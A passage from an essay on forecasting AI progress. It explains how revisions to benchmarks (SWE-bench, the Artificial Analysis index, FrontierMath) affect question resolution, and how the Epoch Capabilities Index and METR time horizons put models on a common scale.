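The formula has two weak points. A model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key and get credit for it. The faulty problems may also have been easier or harder than the sound ones. If a model had scored 60% on version 1, the formula would give it an impossible 105%. Epoch AI relies on the formula only when it has to. It lists the versions as separate benchmarks and, where a model was tested on both, uses only the version 2 score.

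The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that the 2025 survey also used, stayed the same, but OpenAI, a major user, stopped using the benchmark after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. The audit, published in February 2026, found that at least 82 of those problems (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. In July, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, after a further audit.

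By the criterion above, SWE-bench Verified was the same measure after the audit as before, but it measured programming ability less well than people had thought. If the 82 faulty problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, below the survey's median forecast of 88%. A question about the benchmark could still resolve, because other organisations kept running it, and Epoch AI still includes it in the data for its index.

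The maintainers of ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, revised their launch scores in April 2026. In the March edition of their paper, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%. In the April edition, it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Although these scores differ by only 0.13 percentage points, the revision changes the answer to a question about whose model would lead at launch, but not to one about whether any model would reach 1%.

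### One model with 61 points and 53

The two scores for Astra are comparable only if they come from the same setting. Users can choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning, and more effort usually means a higher score. On version 4.1.1, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points at "max" effort and 61 at "high". Astra's 53 points were at max, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Willison quotes the sentence with the 61 points from the company's first announcement, and it doesn't give Astra's setting. But it puts Astra level with Sol, which scored 61 at max, and the next two sentences compare Astra with other models at max, so Astra's 61 is very probably for max as well. If it came from a lower setting, Astra would most likely have scored at least as much at max, and the old version would still have given a "yes"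 at 60.

Seven other models have published scores on both versions. The older scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) and an August post by Willison. The newer ones come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3. All are for max effort, except that the company gives no effort level for Claude Fable 5's newer score.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
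|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

The simplest conversion uses Astra alone. Its score fell from 61 to 53, so the resolver could subtract 8 from every threshold, which turns 60 into 52 and 80 into 72. Or the resolver could multiply every threshold by 53/61, which turns 60 into 52.1 and 80 into 69.5. Both methods convert Astra's score exactly, so they almost agree for thresholds near 61. At 80 they are 2.5 points apart, and one model's scores aren't enough to tell which method is better.

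Both methods are wrong for the other models. Opus 5, Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol all scored above 60 on the old version and below 52 on the new one. If the resolver had chosen Sol as the shared model, subtraction would have turned 60 into 46.

A second model helps only if its old score is far enough from the first model's. Muse Spark 1.3 and Opus 5 were one point apart on the old version, and the line through them rises 3 new points for every old one. It converts an old score of 80 to 102, but the index stops at 100. The company rounds these scores to whole points, so the real gap between the two models could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost two points, and the slope depends heavily on that gap. Luna and Fable 5.1 were 14 points apart, so rounding matters much less. The line through them converts an old score of 60 to 46.6 and 80 to 68.

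With several shared models spread over the range, the resolver can use the general linear formula

y = a + bx,

where x is the old score, y is the new one, b stretches or compresses the scale and a shifts it. Subtracting 8 is the special case b = 1 and a = −8, and multiplying by 53/61 is the case a = 0. The usual method, least squares, chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For the seven models other than Astra, the result is

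y = −27.1 + 1.22x.

This formula converts an old score of 60 to 46.3 and 80 to 70.8. None of the seven models is more than 1.8 points from the line. But the formula can't hold over the whole range, since it gives a negative score to any model that scored below 22 on the old version. The value for 80 is also a guess, because none of these models scored above 66.

Astra was left out of the calculation, so it can be used to test the line. The line predicts a score of 47.5 on version 4.3, and Astra scored 53. That 5.5-point error is three times the largest error among the other seven. The quick check also fails, because Astra and Sol were level on the old version but are six points apart on the new one, and rounding can't explain that gap. By the criterion, versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 are different measures.

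More than half of Astra's six-point lead over Sol comes from tests added since version 4.1.1. In the published results, Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The test makes up 10% of the index, so this adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead. Three other new tests add about 1.5 points in total: AA-Briefcase (simulated projects lasting several weeks), AutomationBench-AA, and GDP.pdf (long professional documents). The estimate for AA-Briefcase assumes that the company already used its current formula for turning ratings into points.

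Version 4.2 also came at an awkward time, on 4 September, one day after Astra had failed to beat its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it had been preparing the changes for months and had held updates back to keep the index stable while companies released major models. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check whether Astra's surprising result affected the decision. They wouldn't need to if Artificial Analysis announced the dates of new versions well in advance.

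### How price indices replace their items

Economists who measure inflation have had to solve a similar problem. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services, but households stop buying some things and start buying others, so statistical offices have to replace the basket regularly. The established way to join the old basket to the new one is chain-linking. Statisticians price both baskets in the same month, use the old one for price changes up to that month and the new one for changes after it, and multiply the changes together.

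Suppose that the old basket costs £200 in January 2025 and £206 in January 2026, a rise of 3%. The new basket costs £250 in January 2026 and £255 a year later, a rise of 2%. If the index starts at 100, it ends at

100 × 1.03 × 1.02 = 105.06.

The calculation excludes the difference between £206 and £250, because that difference comes from the change of basket, not from inflation.

A set of models run on both versions of a benchmark serves the same purpose as the month in which both baskets have prices. Running these models costs more than collecting a second round of prices. Testing Astra on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index cost an average of $3.26 per task. Developers also sometimes withdraw old models, so nobody can test them on the new version. Epoch AI at first added version 2 scores only for a selection of notable models.

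Small errors build up along a chain. If every link is 0.5% too high, the index is 5.1% too high after ten links, because 1.005¹⁰ = 1.051. Random errors build up more slowly because some cancel out. If each link is typically off by one point in either direction, the total after ten links is typically off by about 3.2 points, the square root of ten.

The Intelligence Index went through four links between early June and September 2026, from version 4.0 to 4.1, 4.1.1, 4.2 and 4.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in early June, and the model ended with 50. Subtracting the difference turns a threshold of 60 on version 4.0 into 45.1 on version 4.3. But suppose that the resolver uses a different model at each stage:

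1. Claude Opus 4.8 for the step from 4.0 to 4.1. It fell from 61.4, in the copy of the leaderboard in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), to the 56 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).
2. Luna for the step to 4.1.1. It rose from 51 to 52.
3. Sol for the two steps to 4.3 together. It fell from 61 to 47.

The threshold is then 60 − 5.4 + 1 − 14 = 41.6, which is 3.5 points lower. Each choice looks reasonable by itself. MEO Advisors does not list the models' settings, which may account for part of the difference.

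Comparing shared models can also reveal larger changes than an announcement suggests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1, it reported that most models' scores had changed by less than a point. Yet the published scores of Fable 5, Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 each rose by 2 points from July to early September, or at least 1 point before rounding. These three may be exceptions, or something else may have changed in those weeks.

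### Freeze, follow or convert

A question's criteria can use the benchmark version that was current when the question opened, use the newest version when it closes, or convert the threshold from the old version to the new one. If the question is whether Astra scores "60 or more", using version 4.1.1 gives "yes" and using the newest version gives "no". Converting the threshold gives "yes", because Astra's 53 on the newest version is above the converted threshold, whether that is 46.3 or 52.

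Freezing the benchmark version keeps the question's meaning the same, but someone has to keep running the old version. Artificial Analysis replaced all its published scores when it introduced version 4.1.1. If it does the same each time, a model released in October will never have a score on September's version. Freezing also preserves the old version's mistakes. A question about when a model will reach 90% on Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath could stay open forever, because 43% of the problems were faulty.

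If a question follows the newest version, scores remain available and the resolver only has to open the current page. But forecasters then have to predict the maintainers' decisions as well as the models' abilities. Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 57 on version 5.0.1. A question with a threshold of 55 would have resolved "yes", then "no", then "yes" within about two months. A new version can also change the gap between two models. In early June, Fable 5 was 11 points ahead of the Chinese model MiMo-V2.5-Pro. On version 4.3 it was 24 points ahead, though neither model had changed.

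Converting the threshold keeps it roughly where the author intended, but the author must specify the method in the criteria before anyone knows the scores. Otherwise the resolver can choose between 46.3 and 52 after seeing which models pass at each threshold. The criteria would have to give the formula, the minimum number of shared models and how wide a range their scores must cover. They would also need a rule for thresholds outside the range of those scores, and another for results so close to the converted threshold that error in the conversion line could change the outcome.

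Even a carefully written conversion can give a different result from the old test. Astra's 53 points convert to 65.5 on the old scale, using the line for the other seven models, but its actual score there was 61. If the question had required "65 or more", the conversion would have produced a "yes" when the answer on the old version was "no".

Which drawback is worth accepting depends on what changed. After a change in weighting, freezing the old version is easy as long as the maintainers still publish every component, since the resolver can calculate the old average by hand. The case for following the newest version is strongest when the answer key has been corrected, because the old key counts wrong answers as correct, though a threshold near the top scores may then be easier to reach than its author intended. When the scoring rule changes, the resolver can freeze the old rule if the maintainers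 publish the models' answers or report both figures, as Artificial Analysis does for AutomationBench-AA. Conversion is most useful when the task set changes and nobody will run the old tasks again, but that is also when a model like Astra is most likely to fall far from the line.

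## Putting different tests on one scale

Models that have taken both tests can link two versions of one benchmark, or two benchmarks with no tasks in common. For example, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, and 19% on FrontierMath, both at its medium effort setting, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who saw these results would probably rate a model that scored 60% on FrontierMath above one that scored 75% on the mock AIME, even if neither had taken the other's test. They would need to know how much harder FrontierMath is to say how far apart the two models are.

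### From exam questions to benchmarks

Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by estimating each student's ability and the difficulty of each question (or "item") together. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. A student who gets half of a hard paper right can therefore get a higher ability estimate than one who gets three quarters of an easy paper right.

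The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, which it estimates jointly from many benchmarks. It applies the same idea to models instead of students, and to whole benchmarks instead of questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

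The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of ECI scores.

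To get from a score s to a capability, turn the formula round:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α.

Suppose a model scores 73% on test A, which has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, the model's capability is about 140 + 1 / 0.1 = 150. Another model scores 50% on test B, which has a difficulty of 155, so that model's capability is 155. The second model is stronger despite its lower raw score, and it should score about 82% on test A.

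### How shared models fix the difficulties

The example assumes the difficulties of A and B are already known. They come from models that took both tests. Suppose a third model scored 62% on A and 27% on B, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The formula puts this model about 5 points above A's difficulty and about 10 points below B's, so B is about 15 points harder. A fourth model scored 50% on A and 18% on B, which also gives a difference of about 15 points.

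With two shared models, we can also compare the slopes. If the fourth model had scored only 5% on B, the gap between the two models would have been much wider on B than on A, and B would need a slope about four times as steep. Real scores never agree this neatly, so we fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to all the scores.

Two tests can be put on one scale without having a model in common if a third test shares models with each of them. This resembles chain-linking price indices, except that Epoch AI estimates all the links at once, so no single shared model determines the conversion.

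Epoch AI first rescales some scores so that guessing earns zero. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75 = 60%. If a model has results at several effort settings, Epoch AI uses the best one on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives 264 models a score.

### A scale without a natural zero or unit

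The scores can't determine where zero is on the scale, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every expected score, unchanged. They can't determine the size of a point either, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Temperature scales also need a chosen zero and degree size, which Celsius set using the freezing and boiling points of water.

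In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fixed the scale using WinoGrande, a language test related to the Winograd schemas. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65, and they admit that readers can learn little from this number.

For the ECI, Epoch AI uses two anchor models, whose scores stay constant by definition. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. If C is a model's raw capability, and C₁ and C₂ are those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, then

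ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁).

An ECI of 0 doesn't mean a model can do nothing, and a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130. The anchors also have no margin of error. If new results made GPT-5 look worse compared with every other model, its score would stay at 150 and the scores of newer models would rise.

### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind funded the work.

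They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for. R² averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula would fit new scores, because it was tested on the same scores it had been fitted to.

Ho and colleagues also ran a more independent check against time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. They used about 60% of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the relation on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. R² was 0.75 when they replaced the combined score with results from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only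 about ten models. Repeating this check with today's ECI would not be a fair test, because time horizons are now one of its 59 inputs.

The paper also forecasts how capable the best models will be. Their capability had been growing by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) and would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028 if that rate continued. Using the paper's own values for the two anchors, one unit is about 24 ECI points, so the forecast amounts to growth of 13 points a year and an ECI of about 192 by that date.

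The first year went roughly as predicted. A rise of 13 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 gives 161 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A table that Epoch AI published in September lists that model at 162.5.

The method would have done a little worse in September 2024. A line fitted to the scores up to then slightly underestimates the following year's scores, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues chose that date as the hardest case. A trend line can't account for a new technique in advance, and they warn that slower growth in computing power could also make their forecast too high.

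### Looking for an acceleration

A common scale might also show whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the leading models' scores and estimated from the data where the lines met. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first. In the real data, the lines met in April 2024 and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold.

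They tested the procedure on simulated models and benchmarks. In some simulations, the models suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. When the scores were moderately noisy and all models sped up, the procedure detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. That rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and how long the models had been observed.

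That is a high rate of false alarms for a rare event. Say that there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled its pace, and that the procedure never misses a doubling. The chance of an alarm is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.442,

and the chance that an alarm is real is 0.1 / 0.442, or about 23%. If a forecasting question used this procedure as its measure, most of its "yes" outcomes would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

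Comparing slopes also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, at least in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Under the formula, this means that on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten more points multiply the odds, s / (1 − s), by about 2.7, whatever the starting score.

The essay *General capability* objects that the modelling assumptions dictate these intervals, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This seems right, because the distance between two models depends heavily on the choice of curve, although the scores mostly determine which model is ahead. The essay also points out that benchmarks depend partly on which models exist when people design them, and connects this with the apparent acceleration of 2024. Epoch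 AI could check for these effects by refitting the index with a different curve, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model.

### One number for many skills

According to the formula, a more capable model should do better on every benchmark, but real models have strengths and weaknesses. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

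Ho and colleagues also describe Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data. He used principal components analysis, which finds a few separate patterns that explain most of the variation in a table. The strongest pattern was general capability, which is roughly what the ECI measures. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Two models can therefore have the same ECI but very different strengths.

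Epoch AI partly deals with this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other tests. These indices can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software, because the method scales each index to rise at the pace of the general one.

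Researchers outside Epoch AI have refitted the index with four abilities per model instead of one, and included people as test-takers. Most people solve nearly all of the first ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. A single score can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other.

In the four-ability version, each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of the abilities replaces C. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question answering (older tests, mostly saturated). This version was much better than their one-number version at predicting scores that the researchers had left out.

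However, the researchers had only about 6% of the possible scores, or around six per test-taker, and different runs of the program found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models tend to improve on earlier ones in the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. Four numbers describe the models better than one, but with so few scores they also depend more on the researchers' assumptions. A forecasting question about one of these abilities would have to specify those assumptions as well as the threshold.

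### How the choice of tests affects the scores

The difficulty of a very hard benchmark is uncertain because small changes in very low scores move the estimate a lot. If a model scores 1% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the benchmark's difficulty 46 points above the model. If the model scores 2%, the gap falls by 7 points, to 39. Going from 50% to 51% would change it by only 0.4 points. Ho and colleagues think their method probably makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because so few models have done well on them.

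Scores near the top of a benchmark also give less precise estimates. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that uses a simplified version of the index, estimates that a model scoring 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath has an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a model scoring 95% has an ECI of 176, give or take 4. The essay warns readers not to take the exact curves too seriously, but the loss of precision follows from the shape of any such curve.

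Epoch AI launched the index as "saturation-proof". That holds when one benchmark saturates only if harder ones remain, so someone has to keep supplying them. Anthropic computes its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos Preview, most of those benchmarks were already below the model's level, which made the model's score more uncertain.

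The way people divide up tests also affects how much each one counts. Suppose a model has scores on four benchmarks, and someone splits one of them into two halves of equal difficulty. That benchmark now supplies two of five scores instead of one of four, although the model hasn't answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues point out that this is practically the same as doubling the benchmark's weight. Epoch AI's current list includes two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles and two editions of OSWorld. The tests in each pair are different but probably measure similar skills, which then count for more. Using the result of each question instead of each benchmark's average would help, but for many benchmarks those results aren't published.

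Developers can also affect the scores by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model's results on eight benchmarks correspond to capabilities of 144, 146, 148, 150, 150, 152, 154 and 156, which average 150. If the developer publishes only the best four, the average rises to 153, and four results are enough for the index to include the model. Epoch AI limits this problem by running some tests itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on developers' reports, and since most of those are old tests, the problem is probably worse for models from 2023 than for the latest ones.

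Developers can train models to do well on particular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind closed ones.

### Why an old model's score can change

Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the score of another. The June figures below come from ProPakistani (2026), a news site, and the September figures from Epoch AI's table.

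| Model | June 2026 | September 2026 | 90% interval in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |

Both scores rose by about one and a half points in less than three months, although neither model had changed. No model had reached 162 on the June scores, but Fable 5, which was already on the list in June, had reached it on the September scores. In the meantime, Epoch AI had added new models and begun to replace the first version of FrontierMath with the second. Either change could explain the rise.

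Older scores have changed little. The table below converts some of the raw capabilities in the 2025 paper to the ECI scale, using the paper's values for the two anchors, and compares them with the September 2026 scores.

| Model | Raw capability in the paper | Converted to ECI | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
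| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The paper gives values for 15 notable models besides the anchors. Their scores differ by an average of 0.9 points between the two dates. The largest difference is 2.3 points, for Claude Opus 4. Part of it may come from the effort setting, since the paper's value is for one particular setting.

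But 14 of the 15 models score between 125 and 150, between the anchors or close to them, where the scale is most stable. At higher scores, small changes in the anchors have a larger effect. If new results raised the raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5% of the gap between it and GPT-5, and nothing else changed, a model at 140 would fall by about half a point, to 139.5. A model at 170 would rise by about one point, to 171.1, so a new result for a 2024 model could settle a question about 2026 models.

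Changes of method can also move scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry on the index's new Bayesian model to 4 November 2026. Until then, Epoch AI had used least squares, with a small penalty on large values to prevent extreme results. It still uses this method to score models in the separate mathematics and software indices. To get a range for a model's score there, it repeatedly resamples the model's own benchmark results, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates the score each time.

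The Bayesian method produces many plausible sets of values instead of a single best one. A model's ECI is now the average of its values across these sets, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Epoch AI rescales every set so that the anchors are at 130 and 150.

This makes it easier to compare two models. In September the intervals of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlapped almost completely, but the overlap alone doesn't give the probability that Fable 5 is stronger, because the two scores depend on many of the same benchmarks and tend to be wrong in the same direction. With the new method, anyone who has the sets can count how often each model has the higher score. If Fable 5 scored higher in 620 of 1,000 sets, the probability would be 62%.

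Least squares treats a score five percentage points away from the prediction the same on every benchmark and at every level. The Bayesian method instead estimates how noisy each benchmark is and expects less noise near 0% and 100%. If the typical error on a benchmark is 10 points when the expected score is 50%, it is only 2.8 points when the expected score is 98%. A five-point miss is therefore fairly surprising at 98% but not at 50%. Epoch AI now also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model, so a new model that nearly saturates most of its tests might have no ECI at first.

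### What an ECI of 170 means

A model with an ECI of 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The formula also predicts its scores on particular tests, such as about 88% on WeirdML and 99% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. Neither description is enough to tell what work the model could do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which apparently had the two highest scores on the index. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

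In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 under the old method. It had measured a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate the best score would reach 170 about eleven weeks later. A revision of one and a half points, like the one to Fable 5's score over the summer, would move that date by nearly six weeks. Anyone forecasting whether a model will reach 170 by the end of 2026 therefore has to consider Epoch AI's updates as well as new models. A score of 170 also separates two answers in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which lets the resolver make adjustments if the meaning of the scores changes.

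The threshold also depends on the anchors. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the index would be re-based. Epoch AI replied that it roughly planned to try to keep the two anchors fixed as it added benchmarks. It now says in its FAQ that it may revisit them as new models and benchmarks come in. The commenter also worried that the index left out models from before 2023, so nobody could see how well the method would work once today's tests were saturated. Epoch AI answered that it had too little data on those models, and that the index already included many old tests.

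A question's author can guard against a change of anchors by asking for a ratio instead of a number. For a model with score C, the criterion would be

(C − score of GPT-5) / (score of GPT-5 − score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ≥ 1,

with all three scores from the same edition of the index. On the present scale this is the same as "170 or more". If Epoch AI chose new anchors, or moved the whole scale, the ratio would stay the same. It would still change if Epoch AI re-estimated the models or changed its method again, so the author would also have to name the edition. The criteria should also state whether the central estimate is enough. A model at 170.4 with an interval from 167 to 174 would pass, even though the chance that its capability is really above 170 might be little better than even.

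## Scales based on human performance

An ECI score of 170 has no meaning outside the index, but everyone understands hours of work. If a model can finish a programming job that takes a skilled person four hours, that remains true after Epoch AI changes the index's anchors. The argument for measuring models in human working time is that people change little from year to year, so the scale should keep its meaning as models improve.

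Such a scale can also cover a wider range than any one benchmark. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a blog post from 2025, points out that nobody has built a benchmark easy enough to measure GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write complex programs. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts a ten-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale.

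Even if human performance stays stable, a scale based on how long tasks take people works only if longer tasks are also harder for models and a new four-hour task is about as hard as an old one. Researchers also need enough timed tasks at the lengths where the best models begin to fail.

### From human times to a time horizon

The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

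1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A program fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
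4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve as

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. The main difference is that the ECI infers difficulty from models' scores, while METR gets it from people's working times. The 80% horizon follows from the other two numbers:

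80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose that two models each attempt 30 tasks at three different lengths.

| Human time | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| 1 hour | 15 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 4 hours | 6 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Model A has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. Model B has a slope of 0.5 and a 50% horizon of four hours, four times as long as Model A's. But both models solve 80% of 15-minute tasks, so their 80% horizons are the same.

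On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdko. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR measured in December 2025, had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. A forecasting question about "time horizon" that doesn't specify the success rate could therefore have two very different answers.

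A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR (2026) lists confusion between the two as a common misreading, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

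### Whose working time counts

The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, perhaps by up to ten times. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and biased towards METR's peers.

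A different group of people could change the horizons, but if they took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the time the best horizon takes to double (the doubling time) changed by less than 10% in every variation.

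How METR treats failed attempts also affects the level. If two people finish a task in one and two hours and a third gives up after eight, the geometric mean of the successes is 1.4 hours. Counting the third person as having taken eight hours raises the mean to 2.5 hours, which is probably still too low. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

The growth rate is less reliable if the error in the recorded times depends on task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would seem to grow too slowly. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

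The time people need for a task can change as their tools improve, even if their skills stay the same. A programmer with an AI assistant might take one hour to finish a task that used to take three. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the models, which helps, but a forecasting question that runs for ten years would also need to define "unaided" human work.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

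In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the chart's premise flawed. He objects, among other things, to using human time as a measure of difficulty. One task, a payment system with a 3,000-word specification, took experts 23 hours 37 minutes on average. People spend part of that time reading and typing, which a model does far more quickly, so tasks that take people the same number of hours could differ greatly in difficulty.

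Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 models on 228 tasks to check how closely the time a task takes humans is related to its difficulty for models. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for models. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

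This strengthens the case for using time horizons today, because the best models are now past the flat stretch. It also makes past trends less reliable for forecasting, since part of the rise from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of about an hour may have come from the shape of the scale.

### Two revisions in 2026

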